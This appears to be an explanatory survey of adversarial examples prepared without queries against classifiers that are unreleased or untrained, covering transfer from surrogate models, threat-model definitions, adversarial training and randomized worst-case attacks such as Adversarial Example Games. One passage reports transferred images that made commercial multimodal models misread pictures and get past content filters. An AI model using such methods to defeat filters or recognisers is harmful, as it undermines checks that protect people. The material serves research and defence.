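# Attacking classifiers before they are released: adversarial examples prepared without any queries

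## Adversarial examples and models that cannot be queried

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier, such as a photograph or a program file, that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Most research assumes that the attacker has a copy of the classifier, or can at least send it inputs and see the outputs. But an attacker may have to prepare the input before the builder has released the classifier or even trained it. The altered input then has to work against a model the attacker has never queried.

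### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier that reads handwritten digits might take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers. It outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the label is the digit with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities using a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. The parameters normally stay fixed after training. A malware detector works in the same way with two classes, harmful and benign. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly.

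People were fooling classifiers before neural networks became common. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the first publication on this to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that good image classifiers would mislabel a picture after a change that people could hardly see. After they altered one randomly chosen set of photographs, a network labelled every one an ostrich.

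*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition, which sets two conditions on an input x and a change δ. The classifier must give x + δ a wrong label, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Without the limit, anyone could get a picture of a cat labelled "dog" by replacing it with a picture of a dog. Researchers most often measure the size of δ by the largest change to any single input value. For small colour photographs, a common budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on its 255-step scale. Other measures include the number of altered pixels and the straight-line distance between the two images.

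All of these stand in for what a person would notice, and they suit images better than other inputs. An altered program still has to run, and altered network traffic still has to be valid, whatever the size of the change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough using the arithmetic of a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the sign of the total. Suppose such a classifier takes 3,072 input values (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a total above zero means "cat" and one below zero means "dog". A picture of a cat scores +1.5. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers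 the total by only about 0.0006, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 1.93, so the score falls to −0.43 and the label becomes "dog".

If the attacker had picked the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.035. With 30 input values instead of 3,072, even the best choice of directions would have moved it by only 0.02. In general, the largest possible shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so for a fixed ε it grows with the number of inputs.

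Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether increasing each input value would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this single step made one network mislabel 89.4% of the images, though people can still read the digits. Later attacks repeat the step many times with smaller moves.

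Researchers still disagree about whether near-linearity is the real cause. In the alternative geometric account of Salvatore and colleagues, the images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class spread over roughly 20, so almost any picture lies close to some image the network would call a cat. The vulnerability itself is well established. The ordinary network they examined had an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack with a budget of 8/255.

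An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, for example by labeling a stop sign as something else. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label, such as "yield sign". Targeted attacks are at least as hard, because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. For a malware detector with two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because each input has only one possible wrong label. The attack success rate for either kind is the share of attacked inputs that get the result the attacker wanted.

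The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies all of this as evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, rather than poisoning, in which the attacker alters its training data.

### Three levels of access

How an attacker finds a good δ depends on their access to the target model, the classifier they want to fool. An attacker with full access has the parameters, and can compute gradients and check results on their own machine as often as they like. An attacker with query access can only send inputs to the target model and see its output. An attacker with no access makes a no-query attack.

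"White-box" means that the attacker has full access to the model, but "black-box" covers both attackers who may send thousands of queries and attackers who may send none. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by specifying that its attacker makes zero queries while preparing the attack.

Queries show the attacker whether an attempt has worked. If an altered image still gets the correct label, the attacker can revise it and try again. If the service returns probabilities as well as labels, the attacker also learns how close the attempt came, and can make small changes to the input to estimate the gradient that full access would have supplied. Labels alone are less informative, but they still let the attacker search along the border between two classes for the point nearest to the original image. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than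 1,000 queries.

An attacker can also use queries to collect training data for an imitation of the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic images to a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then made adversarial examples on the substitute, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. With 800 queries to each, the same strategy led a model hosted by Amazon to mislabel 96.19% of the adversarial examples and one hosted by Google to mislabel 88.94%.

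### Why there may be nothing to query

None of this works on a model that the attacker cannot query. The builder may not have released the model yet, or may not even have trained it. A person who posts a photograph today cannot test it on a face recogniser that someone will train next year. If a known model is about to be replaced, the attacker can query the current version freely, but the answers come from a different model than the one that will process the altered input.

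Attackers cannot query some models even when those models are already in use. *PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against attacks made without queries, gives the examples of authentication and malware detection, where it assumes that the defender catches the attacker as soon as one attempt fails. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows which traffic features the classifier uses and can train a model on public data, but cannot query the classifier itself. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards and Forsythe, 2021) gives medicine as another field where an attacker might have to work without queries.

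A hidden traffic classifier has definite parameters, and the attacker's only problem is that they are secret. If a model is still untrained, its builder can change the design, the training data and the defences, possibly after seeing the attack. From here on, an upcoming model is any target that is unreleased or untrained when the attacker prepares the attack. At best, the attacker has some idea of the range of models the target might turn out to be. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) formalizes this idea.

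### Transfer

Attacking a classifier without inspecting or querying it is feasible only because classifiers share many weaknesses. An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, which is called transfer. This lets the attacker work on a surrogate, a model they can inspect and use in place of the target.

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the same paper that named adversarial examples. In one experiment, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then altered test images just enough to fool a network from the first half every time. A network of the same design from the second half got only 5.9% of these images wrong, compared with 2.4% for images with a similar amount of random noise. When they enlarged the same alterations from an average size of 0.062 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while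 random noise of that size produced 2.7%. A change that only just fools the surrogate may well fail on another model, so an attacker who cannot test has a reason to use more of the allowed distortion than the surrogate requires.

Researchers only partly understand why adversarial examples transfer between models. NIST reports, citing several papers, that models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping borders between classes, so a change that moves an input across the border in one model tends to do the same in another. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) concludes that hiding a model's parameters and refusing queries do not protect it effectively if the attacker can train their own model on a compatible dataset.

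Richards and Forsythe point out that transfer studies had generally given the attacker the victim's exact training data. When they varied how much the attacker's data and classes overlapped with the victim's, success did not change with the overlap as one would expect, and it differed between datasets. So an attacker with roughly the right data cannot easily tell in advance how well an attack will work.

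Published transfer rates can overstate how often an attack succeeds. The most popular measure, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), is the "fooling rate", which counts only the examples that already fool the surrogate. If an attacker alters 100 images, 80 fool the surrogate, and 40 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%. If none of the other 20 fool the target, the attack success rate is 40%.

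Transfer still works on the large commercial systems of 2026. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images using only a standard attack and CLIP models, which are public models that match pictures with text (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026). Models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 then misread the images. In tests on mistaken identity and on getting past content filters, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models. Zhang and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try several versions of an image and keep the one that works. An attacker preparing for an upcoming model cannot do that, and examples made today may also work less well on later models.

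### Adversarial training

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training. Throughout training, the algorithm generates adversarial examples against the current version of the model and trains it on them with the correct labels. This aims to minimize the average worst-case loss over the training examples, rather than the average ordinary loss. An example's worst-case loss is the largest that any change within ε can cause. Finding the exact worst case is too hard, so in practice an attack algorithm approximates it.

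Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training on a digit classifier. It cut the network's error against their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the unhardened network caused an error of 19.6% on the hardened one, so with this simple method, an attacker using the unhardened network did no worse than one with full access to the hardened network. Later versions train against stronger attacks, which, as NIST notes, gives a more resistant model.

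Hardening a model takes more computation, because the builder has to generate attacks throughout training, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 hardened models. The most resistant one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack with a budget of 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the hardened CIFAR-10 models at this budget were still 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture.

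The 75.28% accuracy was measured against attack algorithms with full access to the model. Someone attacking without queries should therefore expect to do worse, although a stronger attack than those in the test might push the accuracy lower. Even so, after more than a decade of work, the best model on this benchmark still gets about a quarter of small photographs wrong under attack, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, calls robustness to small bounded changes "largely unsolved". Builders who care mostly about accuracy on ordinary inputs have a reason not to harden their models, and an attacker working before release may not know whether the builder will do so.

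## What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker who makes no queries may still know the target model's design or have the same training data, or may know nothing except the task. Papers on no-query attacks make very different assumptions about this knowledge, sometimes under nearly identical names. Most of them assume that the target model already exists but the attacker can't access it, so some of their other assumptions may be unreasonable for a model that nobody has trained yet.

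### Four definitions

*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blind" attacker, who has no access to the target but has a small set of labelled examples from the same distribution as the target's training data. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the attacker had 100 examples to train a surrogate and 50 to check it, while the full training set held 50,000. In a targeted attack with a budget of 10% of the largest possible change, 66% of the examples that worked on the surrogate also made the target give the chosen wrong digit.

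Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave the attacker more. They write the making of a target model as

h ← train(H, X, Y, r)

where h is the finished model, H is the architecture (the layout of the network, before training has set its parameters), X and Y are the training inputs and their labels, and r is the randomness that training uses, for example to choose the starting parameters. Their "non-interactive" attacker knows the procedure "train" and the architecture H, and can draw fresh examples from the distribution behind X and Y. The attacker does not know r or the parameters of h. Knowing the procedure includes knowing any defence that is part of it, such as adversarial training. This generosity makes sense in a paper that proposes a defence, because a defence that holds up against a well-informed attacker does not depend on secrecy. The attackers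 in the paper's own experiments knew even more, since they had the target's exact training data, though they always used a different architecture.

*Adversarial Example Games* assumes that the attacker knows a range of possible designs rather than the exact one. In its "NoBox" setting, the attacker knows a hypothesis class, which is a set of models that includes the target. They also have a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, and can train a representative classifier, meaning a model of their own from the hypothesis class. The reference dataset narrows the class, because the attacker can disregard any model that does badly on it. At one extreme, the class contains only the target, and the attacker knows everything. At the other, the paper's example is the class of all DenseNets, a family of image classifiers, which it describes as "almost no knowledge at all". That is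 fair compared with full access, and the class is broad, since DenseNets can also represent ordinary convolutional networks. But an attacker preparing for an upcoming model would probably know less, because the builder might choose a design from another family or one that hasn't been invented yet.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) uses almost the same name for a much harder setting. Its "no-box" attacker has no queries, no parameters, no large training set and no model that someone else has trained on one. The attacker has only a few examples from the same problem domain, typically no more than 20 images from two classes. An ordinary classifier just memorizes so few images, so Li and colleagues had to train another kind of network as the surrogate. Their attacks still worked on a range of classifiers.

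Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later formally defined this setting in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker has neither the target's training data nor its outputs, only a few samples that the target will probably label correctly. They explain that the samples have to be few because an attacker with as many as the builder had could train a model close to the target, and keeping the training data secret would no longer matter.

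The last column of the table tests each definition against a target that does not exist yet.

| Setting | Attacker's data | What the attacker knows about the target | Does it hold for an untrained target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (Hosseini and colleagues) | A small labelled set from the same distribution as the training data | No details of the design | Only if the builder's future data resemble today's |
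| Non-interactive (Tramèr and colleagues) | Fresh examples from the same distribution | Architecture and training procedure, including defences | Only if the builder's plans are public and do not change |
| NoBox (*Adversarial Example Games*) | A reference dataset similar to the training data | A hypothesis class that contains the target | Yes, if the class is wide enough to contain the future model and the data stay similar |
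| No-box (Li and colleagues) | A few examples, typically 20 or fewer | The problem domain | Yes, if the task stays the same |

The most reliable definitions assume the least about what the attacker knows. But the no-box setting is probably too strict for most attackers who work with photographs, because they can download large datasets and good classifiers. It fits better in fields where nobody publishes such classifiers.

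Other papers restrict the attacker in further ways. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) allows only one surrogate per attack. The text-classification attack in *Q-FAKER* (2025) produces one altered sentence and gets one attempt. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an attacker who is not allowed to probe the target, knows little or nothing about it, and therefore has to construct examples that fool most models. This description comes closest to the position of someone attacking an unreleased model.

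### A wider taxonomy

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security), sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker has. They used four axes:

- Query access: whether the attacker can send inputs to the target before the real attack.
- Feedback: whether the target returns only a label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for every class.
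- Quality of data: whether the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all, in both inputs and labels.
- Quantity of data: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Suya and colleagues added the availability of pre-trained models as a sub-axis. An attacker who downloads one may have no data but still benefits from the data used to train it. In such a case, Suya and colleagues record the quantity of data as zero and base the quality on the model's training data.

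An upcoming model falls under "no query access", so the feedback axis does not apply. The attacker can often collect plenty of data, for example from the web, but it will probably overlap only partly with the data the builder ends up using. Suya and colleagues found no published attack that combines no queries, plentiful data and partial overlap. They call having plenty of poorly matched data, in general, "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". Some published work covers partial overlap when the attacker uses a downloaded model instead of training one. But most research on attacks without queries assumes complete overlap, much as Richards and Forsythe observed.

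The taxonomy is also hard to apply to a target that does not exist yet. Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker's data might count as sufficient if a surrogate trained on them comes within some margin of the target's accuracy, but an untrained model has no accuracy to compare with. The degree of overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data is also not fixed until the builder chooses the training data. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy leaves out targets that change over time.

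### What can be known in advance

The survey *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) divides the information an attacker might have into what the defender uses, what the defender generates (such as the model's parameters) and what is public. Before the model is trained, the generated information does not exist, and the defender may not yet have decided what to use. The attacker then has only public information and guesses about how the defender will use it.

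The classifier's task is usually the safest thing for an attacker to guess. Someone building a face recogniser will train it to tell faces apart, and will probably not release it unless it does this well on ordinary pictures. The attacker can therefore use a reference dataset to rule out models that do the task too poorly to be useful to the builder. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) is one exception. There, the attacker knows which public encoder (a pre-trained network that turns an input into a list of features) the builder will use, but not for what task.

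If the builder starts from a public model, the attacker may be able to obtain much of the target before it exists. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied this for speech recognition, where companies often adapt a public model with their own recordings. Attacks prepared only on the public model raised the average word error rate of the adapted models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Transcribing speech is a different problem from classification, but the timing is relevant because the public model is available before the adaptation starts. The attacker still has to guess which public model the builder will choose, and a better one may come out in the meantime.

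A wrong guess about the architecture seems to weaken some attacks much more than others. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested attacks on five detectors of faked faces. The strongest attack succeeded on 99.6% of images when they prepared it on the target detector itself, and on 89.8% when they prepared it on a detector with a different architecture. For an attack designed specifically for such detectors, the success rate fell from 85.8% to 59.9%. These differences probably overstate how much knowing the architecture helps, because the attacker in the first case also had the target's parameters. All five detectors learned from the same dataset, so the attacker had guessed the training data correctly in every test.

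Good information about the training data can make up for much of what an attacker doesn't know about the classifier. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published results for one attack on ordinary image classifiers, which already mislabelled about 25% of the unaltered images. With the target's parameters and training data, the attack led to an average error rate of 97.82%. Without the parameters, but with the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures, it still led to 93.48%. An attacker working before release cannot count on knowing the training data, because the builder can still change them.

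Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem when they tried to attack the classifiers of large technology companies without knowing what data the companies had used. They then compared eight situations, in which the attacker's surrogate and the target do or do not match in the source of their data, their architecture and their class balance, which is the share of training examples in each class. For example, one builder of a spam filter might train on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages, while another might keep the natural proportions. Alecci and colleagues collected pictures of the same subjects from Google and Bing as their two sources, and ran about 13,000 tests. Mismatches of all three kinds noticeably reduced the success of the attacks. They also point out that an attacker without access to the target cannot know which situation they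 are in. For an upcoming model, the situation is not even settled, because a builder who starts with today's public datasets may add pictures that people post next year, and these could include the attacker's altered pictures.

The attacker would also like to know whether the builder will harden the model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers did better when the surrogate and target were both hardened or both ordinary. On CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49.2 percentage points more, on average, than the best of the hardened surrogates did. Hardened surrogates did better against hardened targets, but by as little as 4.6 points. An attacker who wrongly expects a hardened model can therefore lose most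 of the attack's effect. Wrongly expecting an ordinary model seems to matter less, partly because attacks on hardened models achieve less anyway.

Nobody can know the random seed (r in Tramèr and colleagues' formula) before training begins. But the attacker can find out how much it matters by training ten surrogates that differ only in their seeds and checking how often an example made on one fools the others. The attacker can run similar tests with existing architectures and datasets.

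Attackers cannot test their examples against a training method that nobody has published, and this is probably the hardest gap for them to close. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which this was decisive. Fawkes, a tool for altering photos so that they mislead face recognisers trained on them, was released in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model released in March 2021. Testing Fawkes on existing models, however many, would not have shown how it would fare against a new kind of model.

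### A hidden model and an untrained model

In the simplest case, success is no harder to estimate against a malware detector that a company has yet to train than against one that it already runs on its mail server. To take invented numbers, suppose the attacker thinks there is a 70% chance that the target is an ordinary model and a 30% chance that it is a hardened one. Suppose also that the altered input has a 90% chance of fooling the ordinary model and a 20% chance of fooling the hardened one. The overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, whether the company chose the model last year or will choose it next year.

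Fenaux and colleagues similarly treat training a target as drawing one model at random from a distribution of possible models for the task. An attacker with the parameters, or with query access, responds to a model that the builder has already fixed. A no-query attacker and the builder in effect move at the same time, because neither adapts to the other's choice. This depends on what each side knows, not when it acts, so it applies even to a hidden model that has been in service for years. It also applies to an untrained model, provided that the builder ignores the attack.

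The two cases differ if the builder does take notice. The attacker has then moved first, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this gives the defender a significant advantage. They reason that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces altered inputs with a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. In the example above, suppose the company notices altered inputs circulating, and the chance that it hardens its model rises from 30% to 80%. The attacker's chance of success drops to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%, although the altered input has not changed.

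An attacker who goes first cannot treat the probabilities of the builder's choices as fixed, because they depend partly on the attack itself, how many people use it and whether the builder hears about it. A one-off alteration that nobody notices may leave those choices unchanged, while a popular tool is likely to prompt a response. A builder whose model is already in service can also respond, but only by retraining or replacing it, and the attacker then faces another unreleased model.

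Much of the theory assumes that the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues noted that research on defences generally had the defender commit to a defence and then face every possible attack. The formal game that Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose also starts with the defender training the model. This order is sensible for testing a defence because it errs in the attacker's favour, but it gives too much advantage to an attacker who has to commit to an attack before the model exists.

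Another difference is that a hidden model can leak. Alecci and colleagues include a case in which attackers obtain information about the victim's system, legally or illegally. An attacker who obtained the parameters could then attack with full access to the model. Before a model is trained, it has no learned parameters to steal, so a leak could reveal at most the builder's plans, which can change.

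### Inputs that can be revised and inputs that cannot

An attacker who prepares an input before the classifier is released loses less by going first if they can change the input later. Someone writing a malicious program, for example, can usually hold it back until a new detector is released. If they can then query the detector, the attack is no longer query-free, and the prepared program is only a starting point. Suya and colleagues describe "hybrid" attacks of this sort, which use a surrogate model to find a good starting point and then refine it with queries.

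Waiting may help the attacker even without queries. If the builder announces which public model they started from, or whether they have hardened the new one, the attacker can train a better surrogate and revise the program before sending it.

Some attackers can try again after a failure. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic check for copyrighted video. Viewers do not mind a cropped picture, so if the check blocks one version, the streamer can presumably try a different crop, having lost little but time. *PubDef* instead assumes that a single failure gets the attacker caught, so the attacker can revise the input only before sending it.

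Someone who alters a photo to prevent face recognition and then posts it can no longer change the alteration once a company has copied the photo from the web, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out. The company chooses its training method afterwards, and can switch whenever a better one appears. The person will probably have no access to the company's model, so they will never find out whether the alteration worked. Switching to a better method of altering photos helps little, because it protects only the photos they post from then on. The company can still use the older ones, since faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

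Radiya-Dixit and colleagues discuss poisoning, which aims to make a model trained on altered photos later fail on unaltered ones. They contrast this with evasion, which they say favours the attacker because the defender has to commit to a defence and the attacker can adapt to it. That is true of a classifier already in service, at least if the attacker can learn something about it. But when someone alters a photo today that a future classifier will be given to label, the attacker commits first and the defender adapts, as in poisoning, even though the attack is still evasion. Only fixed inputs of this kind have to fool a classifier that the attacker has had no chance to learn about.

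They may also have to succeed more than once, because someone who wants to identify the person in an altered photo needs only one model that gets it right. Suppose the photo has a 90% chance of fooling each of ten later models, independently. The chance that it fools all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In practice the results would not be independent, because models share many weaknesses, so the real figure would probably be higher. But the chance of fooling every model can only go down as people train more of them.

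## Choosing one attack against many possible models

A change to an input that works perfectly on one candidate for an upcoming model may do nothing to another, so the attacker needs to score each change against the whole range of candidates. The usual scores are the average result and the worst result, and they can lead the attacker to choose quite different attacks.

### Average and worst-case success

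To maximise average success, the attacker gives each candidate model f a probability p(f) and looks for the change δ with the best overall chance:

maximise over δ: the sum of p(f) over every f that mislabels x + δ

The 69% chance of fooling the malware detector in the earlier example is an average of this kind. When there are too many candidates to list, attackers typically choose a few surrogate models, weight them equally and maximise the average loss.

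To maximise worst-case success, the attacker needs only a hypothesis class F, with no probabilities:

maximise over q: the smallest chance, across all f in F, that f mislabels x + δ when the attacker draws δ from q

Here q is a probability distribution over the changes the budget allows. The attacker may choose a change at random, and the example below shows why choosing at random helps.

The average is the natural aim if the attacker can trust the probabilities. Suppose someone wants to get thousands of pictures past the filters of many companies, none of which will hear about the attack. A few failures do little harm, and the attacker can base the probabilities on what such companies use today. The worst case is a better guide if the builder chooses a model in response to the attack, because the builder will pick whichever candidate resists it best, however unlikely that candidate seemed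 beforehand. The same is true when the attacker has no basis for any probabilities, as with an unpublished training method.

The worst case can be too pessimistic, though. If the class contains a heavily hardened model that almost no builder would accept, the attacker may give up success against the likely models for a small gain against that one. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on which models the attacker leaves out of the class.

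### Two classifiers and a coin toss

A small example shows how far apart the two aims can be. Take two classifiers of inputs that consist of two numbers, x1 and x2:

A(x) = 2x1 + x2

C(x) = −2x1 + 3x2

A classifier is correct when its score is positive and wrong when its score is negative. The input (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.4 on both classifiers, and the attacker can change each of the input's two numbers by at most ε.

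To fool A, the attacker lowers both numbers, which reduces the score by up to 3ε. This works when ε exceeds 0.4/3, or about 0.133. To fool C, the attacker raises x1 and lowers x2, which reduces the score by up to 5ε, so ε only has to exceed 0.08. The two attacks move x1 in opposite directions.

A single change (d1, d2) that fools both classifiers has to meet both of these conditions:

2d1 + d2 < −0.4

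−2d1 + 3d2 < −0.4

Adding the two inequalities cancels d1 and leaves 4d2 < −0.8, so d2 must be below −0.2. This is impossible unless ε exceeds 0.2. With ε at 0.21, the change (−0.1, −0.21) works, giving A a score of −0.01 and C a score of −0.03.

Now suppose ε is 0.15. The attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change.

| Change to the input | Score from A | Score from C |
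|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attack on A: (−0.15, −0.15) | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Attack on C: (+0.15, −0.15) | 0.55 | −0.35 |

An attacker who always uses the same change has a worst-case success rate of zero. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two specialised attacks gives a 50% chance of fooling A and a 50% chance of fooling C. No strategy can guarantee more than 50%, because no change fools both models. The chances of fooling A and C therefore add up to at most 100%, so the smaller is at most 50%.

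If the attacker is 70% sure that the builder will choose A, attacking A every time gives the best average result, a 70% chance of success. The coin toss lowers that chance to 50%, but it still works half the time if the builder chooses C, where the attack on A would certainly fail.

The coin toss never fools both classifiers at once, so it does not help someone whose photo has to get past A this year and C next year. It also fails if the builder sees the altered input before choosing a classifier, because the builder can then pick the one that labels it correctly. Randomising is more useful to someone who alters a large collection of such inputs and tosses the coin separately for each. The builder then has to use one classifier for the whole collection, and either one will mislabel about half of it.

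### Attacks on a known set of models

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, showed how to compute the best random mixture for any finite set of classifiers. Their algorithm starts by giving every classifier the same weight and finds the change that does the most damage to the weighted set. It then lowers the weight of each classifier fooled by that change, so that the next round concentrates on the others. After many rounds, the attacker picks at random among all the changes found. On A and C, the algorithm would alternate between the two specialised attacks and end up close to the coin toss. The hard step is finding the most damaging change in each round. For linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer proved that this step is manageable if the set is small but NP-hard (meaning that no efficient method is known) if the number of classifiers grows with the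 size of the input.

They also tested the method on five public image classifiers, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. An attack on the average of the five networks' outputs reduced their mean accuracy to 26.2%, but the highest accuracy among them was still 55%. The random mixture reduced the mean to 15.12% and the highest to 24.2%. On a set of linear digit classifiers, the guarantee made the attack slightly weaker on average. The best single change left a mean accuracy of 12% and a maximum of 30%, while the mixture left 13.4% and 16.8%.

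In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a single change that fools every model in a set. Their method also shifts weight towards the models hardest to fool, and a setting moves it gradually between the worst case and the plain average. They attacked four digit classifiers with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averaging attack almost always fooled two of the classifiers, but the other two still labelled 41.10% and 35.03% of the images correctly, and only 48.17% of the altered images fooled all four. The worst-case attack raised this to 90.16%, and its mean success rate was also higher, at about 96% against 81%. One probable reason is that the averaging attack maximises average loss, which can keep growing on models that already give the wrong label.

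Aiming for the worst case can therefore have very little downside when the candidate models share enough weaknesses. But the attackers in both experiments had full access to every model in the set and tested their attacks on those same models, whereas a future model will probably not be in the attacker's set.

### Adversarial Example Games

*Adversarial Example Games* extends the worst-case aim from a short list of known models to a whole hypothesis class, such as all networks of a given design. These are too many to attack one by one, so the attacker trains two networks against each other.

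The first network, the generator g, takes an input x, its correct label y and a random value z, and produces an altered input within the budget. The random value lets the generator alter the same input in different ways, like the coin toss between the attacks on A and C. In the tested version, z is a category chosen from as many categories as there are classes, and it may correspond to the wrong label that the altered input is meant to receive.

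The second network is the representative classifier, f, which the attacker trains to label the altered inputs correctly. It stands in for the best opponent that the class has to offer. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

max over g, min over f in F: average of ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(x), y)

Here ℓ is the loss. The first average is over the inputs the attacker wants to alter, and the second is over unaltered reference data. Training repeatedly adjusts the generator's parameters to raise the total and the classifier's parameters to lower it. The attacker then keeps only the generator, which, as *Adversarial Example Games* points out, can alter new inputs with very little computation.

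The reference dataset narrows the class through the second average, which steers training away from classifiers that do well on altered photos but badly on ordinary ones. A larger λ makes this restriction stricter, and the paper reports that the most effective attacks need a λ above zero.

The order of "max" and "min" matters. The attacker chooses a generator first, and the classifier then does as well as it can against that generator. In adversarial training, the builder chooses a model first and the attacker responds. The attacker does go first when the model is not yet released, so the order in *Adversarial Example Games* is appropriate.

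The best attack is different when the attacker must act before the classifier is trained. Suppose that one feature is 0.1 in every picture of a cat and −0.1 in every picture of a dog, and that the attacker can change it by at most ε = 0.2. Against an existing classifier that labels positive values "cat", the attacker should shift the feature by the full 0.2, so that cats have −0.1 and dogs have 0.1. But a classifier trained on these altered pictures will learn the reverse rule. An attacker who goes first should therefore shift each value by only 0.1, which makes the feature zero in every picture, so that no classifier can learn anything from it.

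### The entropy interpretation and a solved case

The cat and dog example also illustrates what the paper calls the F-entropy of a set of altered inputs, which is the lowest average loss that any classifier in F can reach on the set. If the F-entropy is high, even the best classifier in F predicts the labels poorly. If we ignore the term for ordinary inputs, the generator's task is to produce the altered dataset with the highest F-entropy.

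If F contains every possible function, F-entropy equals ordinary conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains to someone who has seen the altered input. If the only feature is zero in every picture and the two classes are equally common, this entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693, and a classifier can only guess. The best attack therefore depends mainly on the data and much less on the details of any one model. This helps someone attacking an upcoming model, because pictures of cats and dogs will look much the same next year even if the classifiers change.

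The paper also proves that F-entropy never increases as the class grows, because a larger class may include a better classifier. It illustrates this with a standard toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. If the class contains only straight-line classifiers, the best attack moves all the points of a crescent by the same amount in the same direction. If it also contains curved boundaries, the best attack pushes the corners of the two crescents towards each other and is less effective. Widening the class to allow for future designs makes it more likely to contain the target, but weakens the attacker's guarantee.

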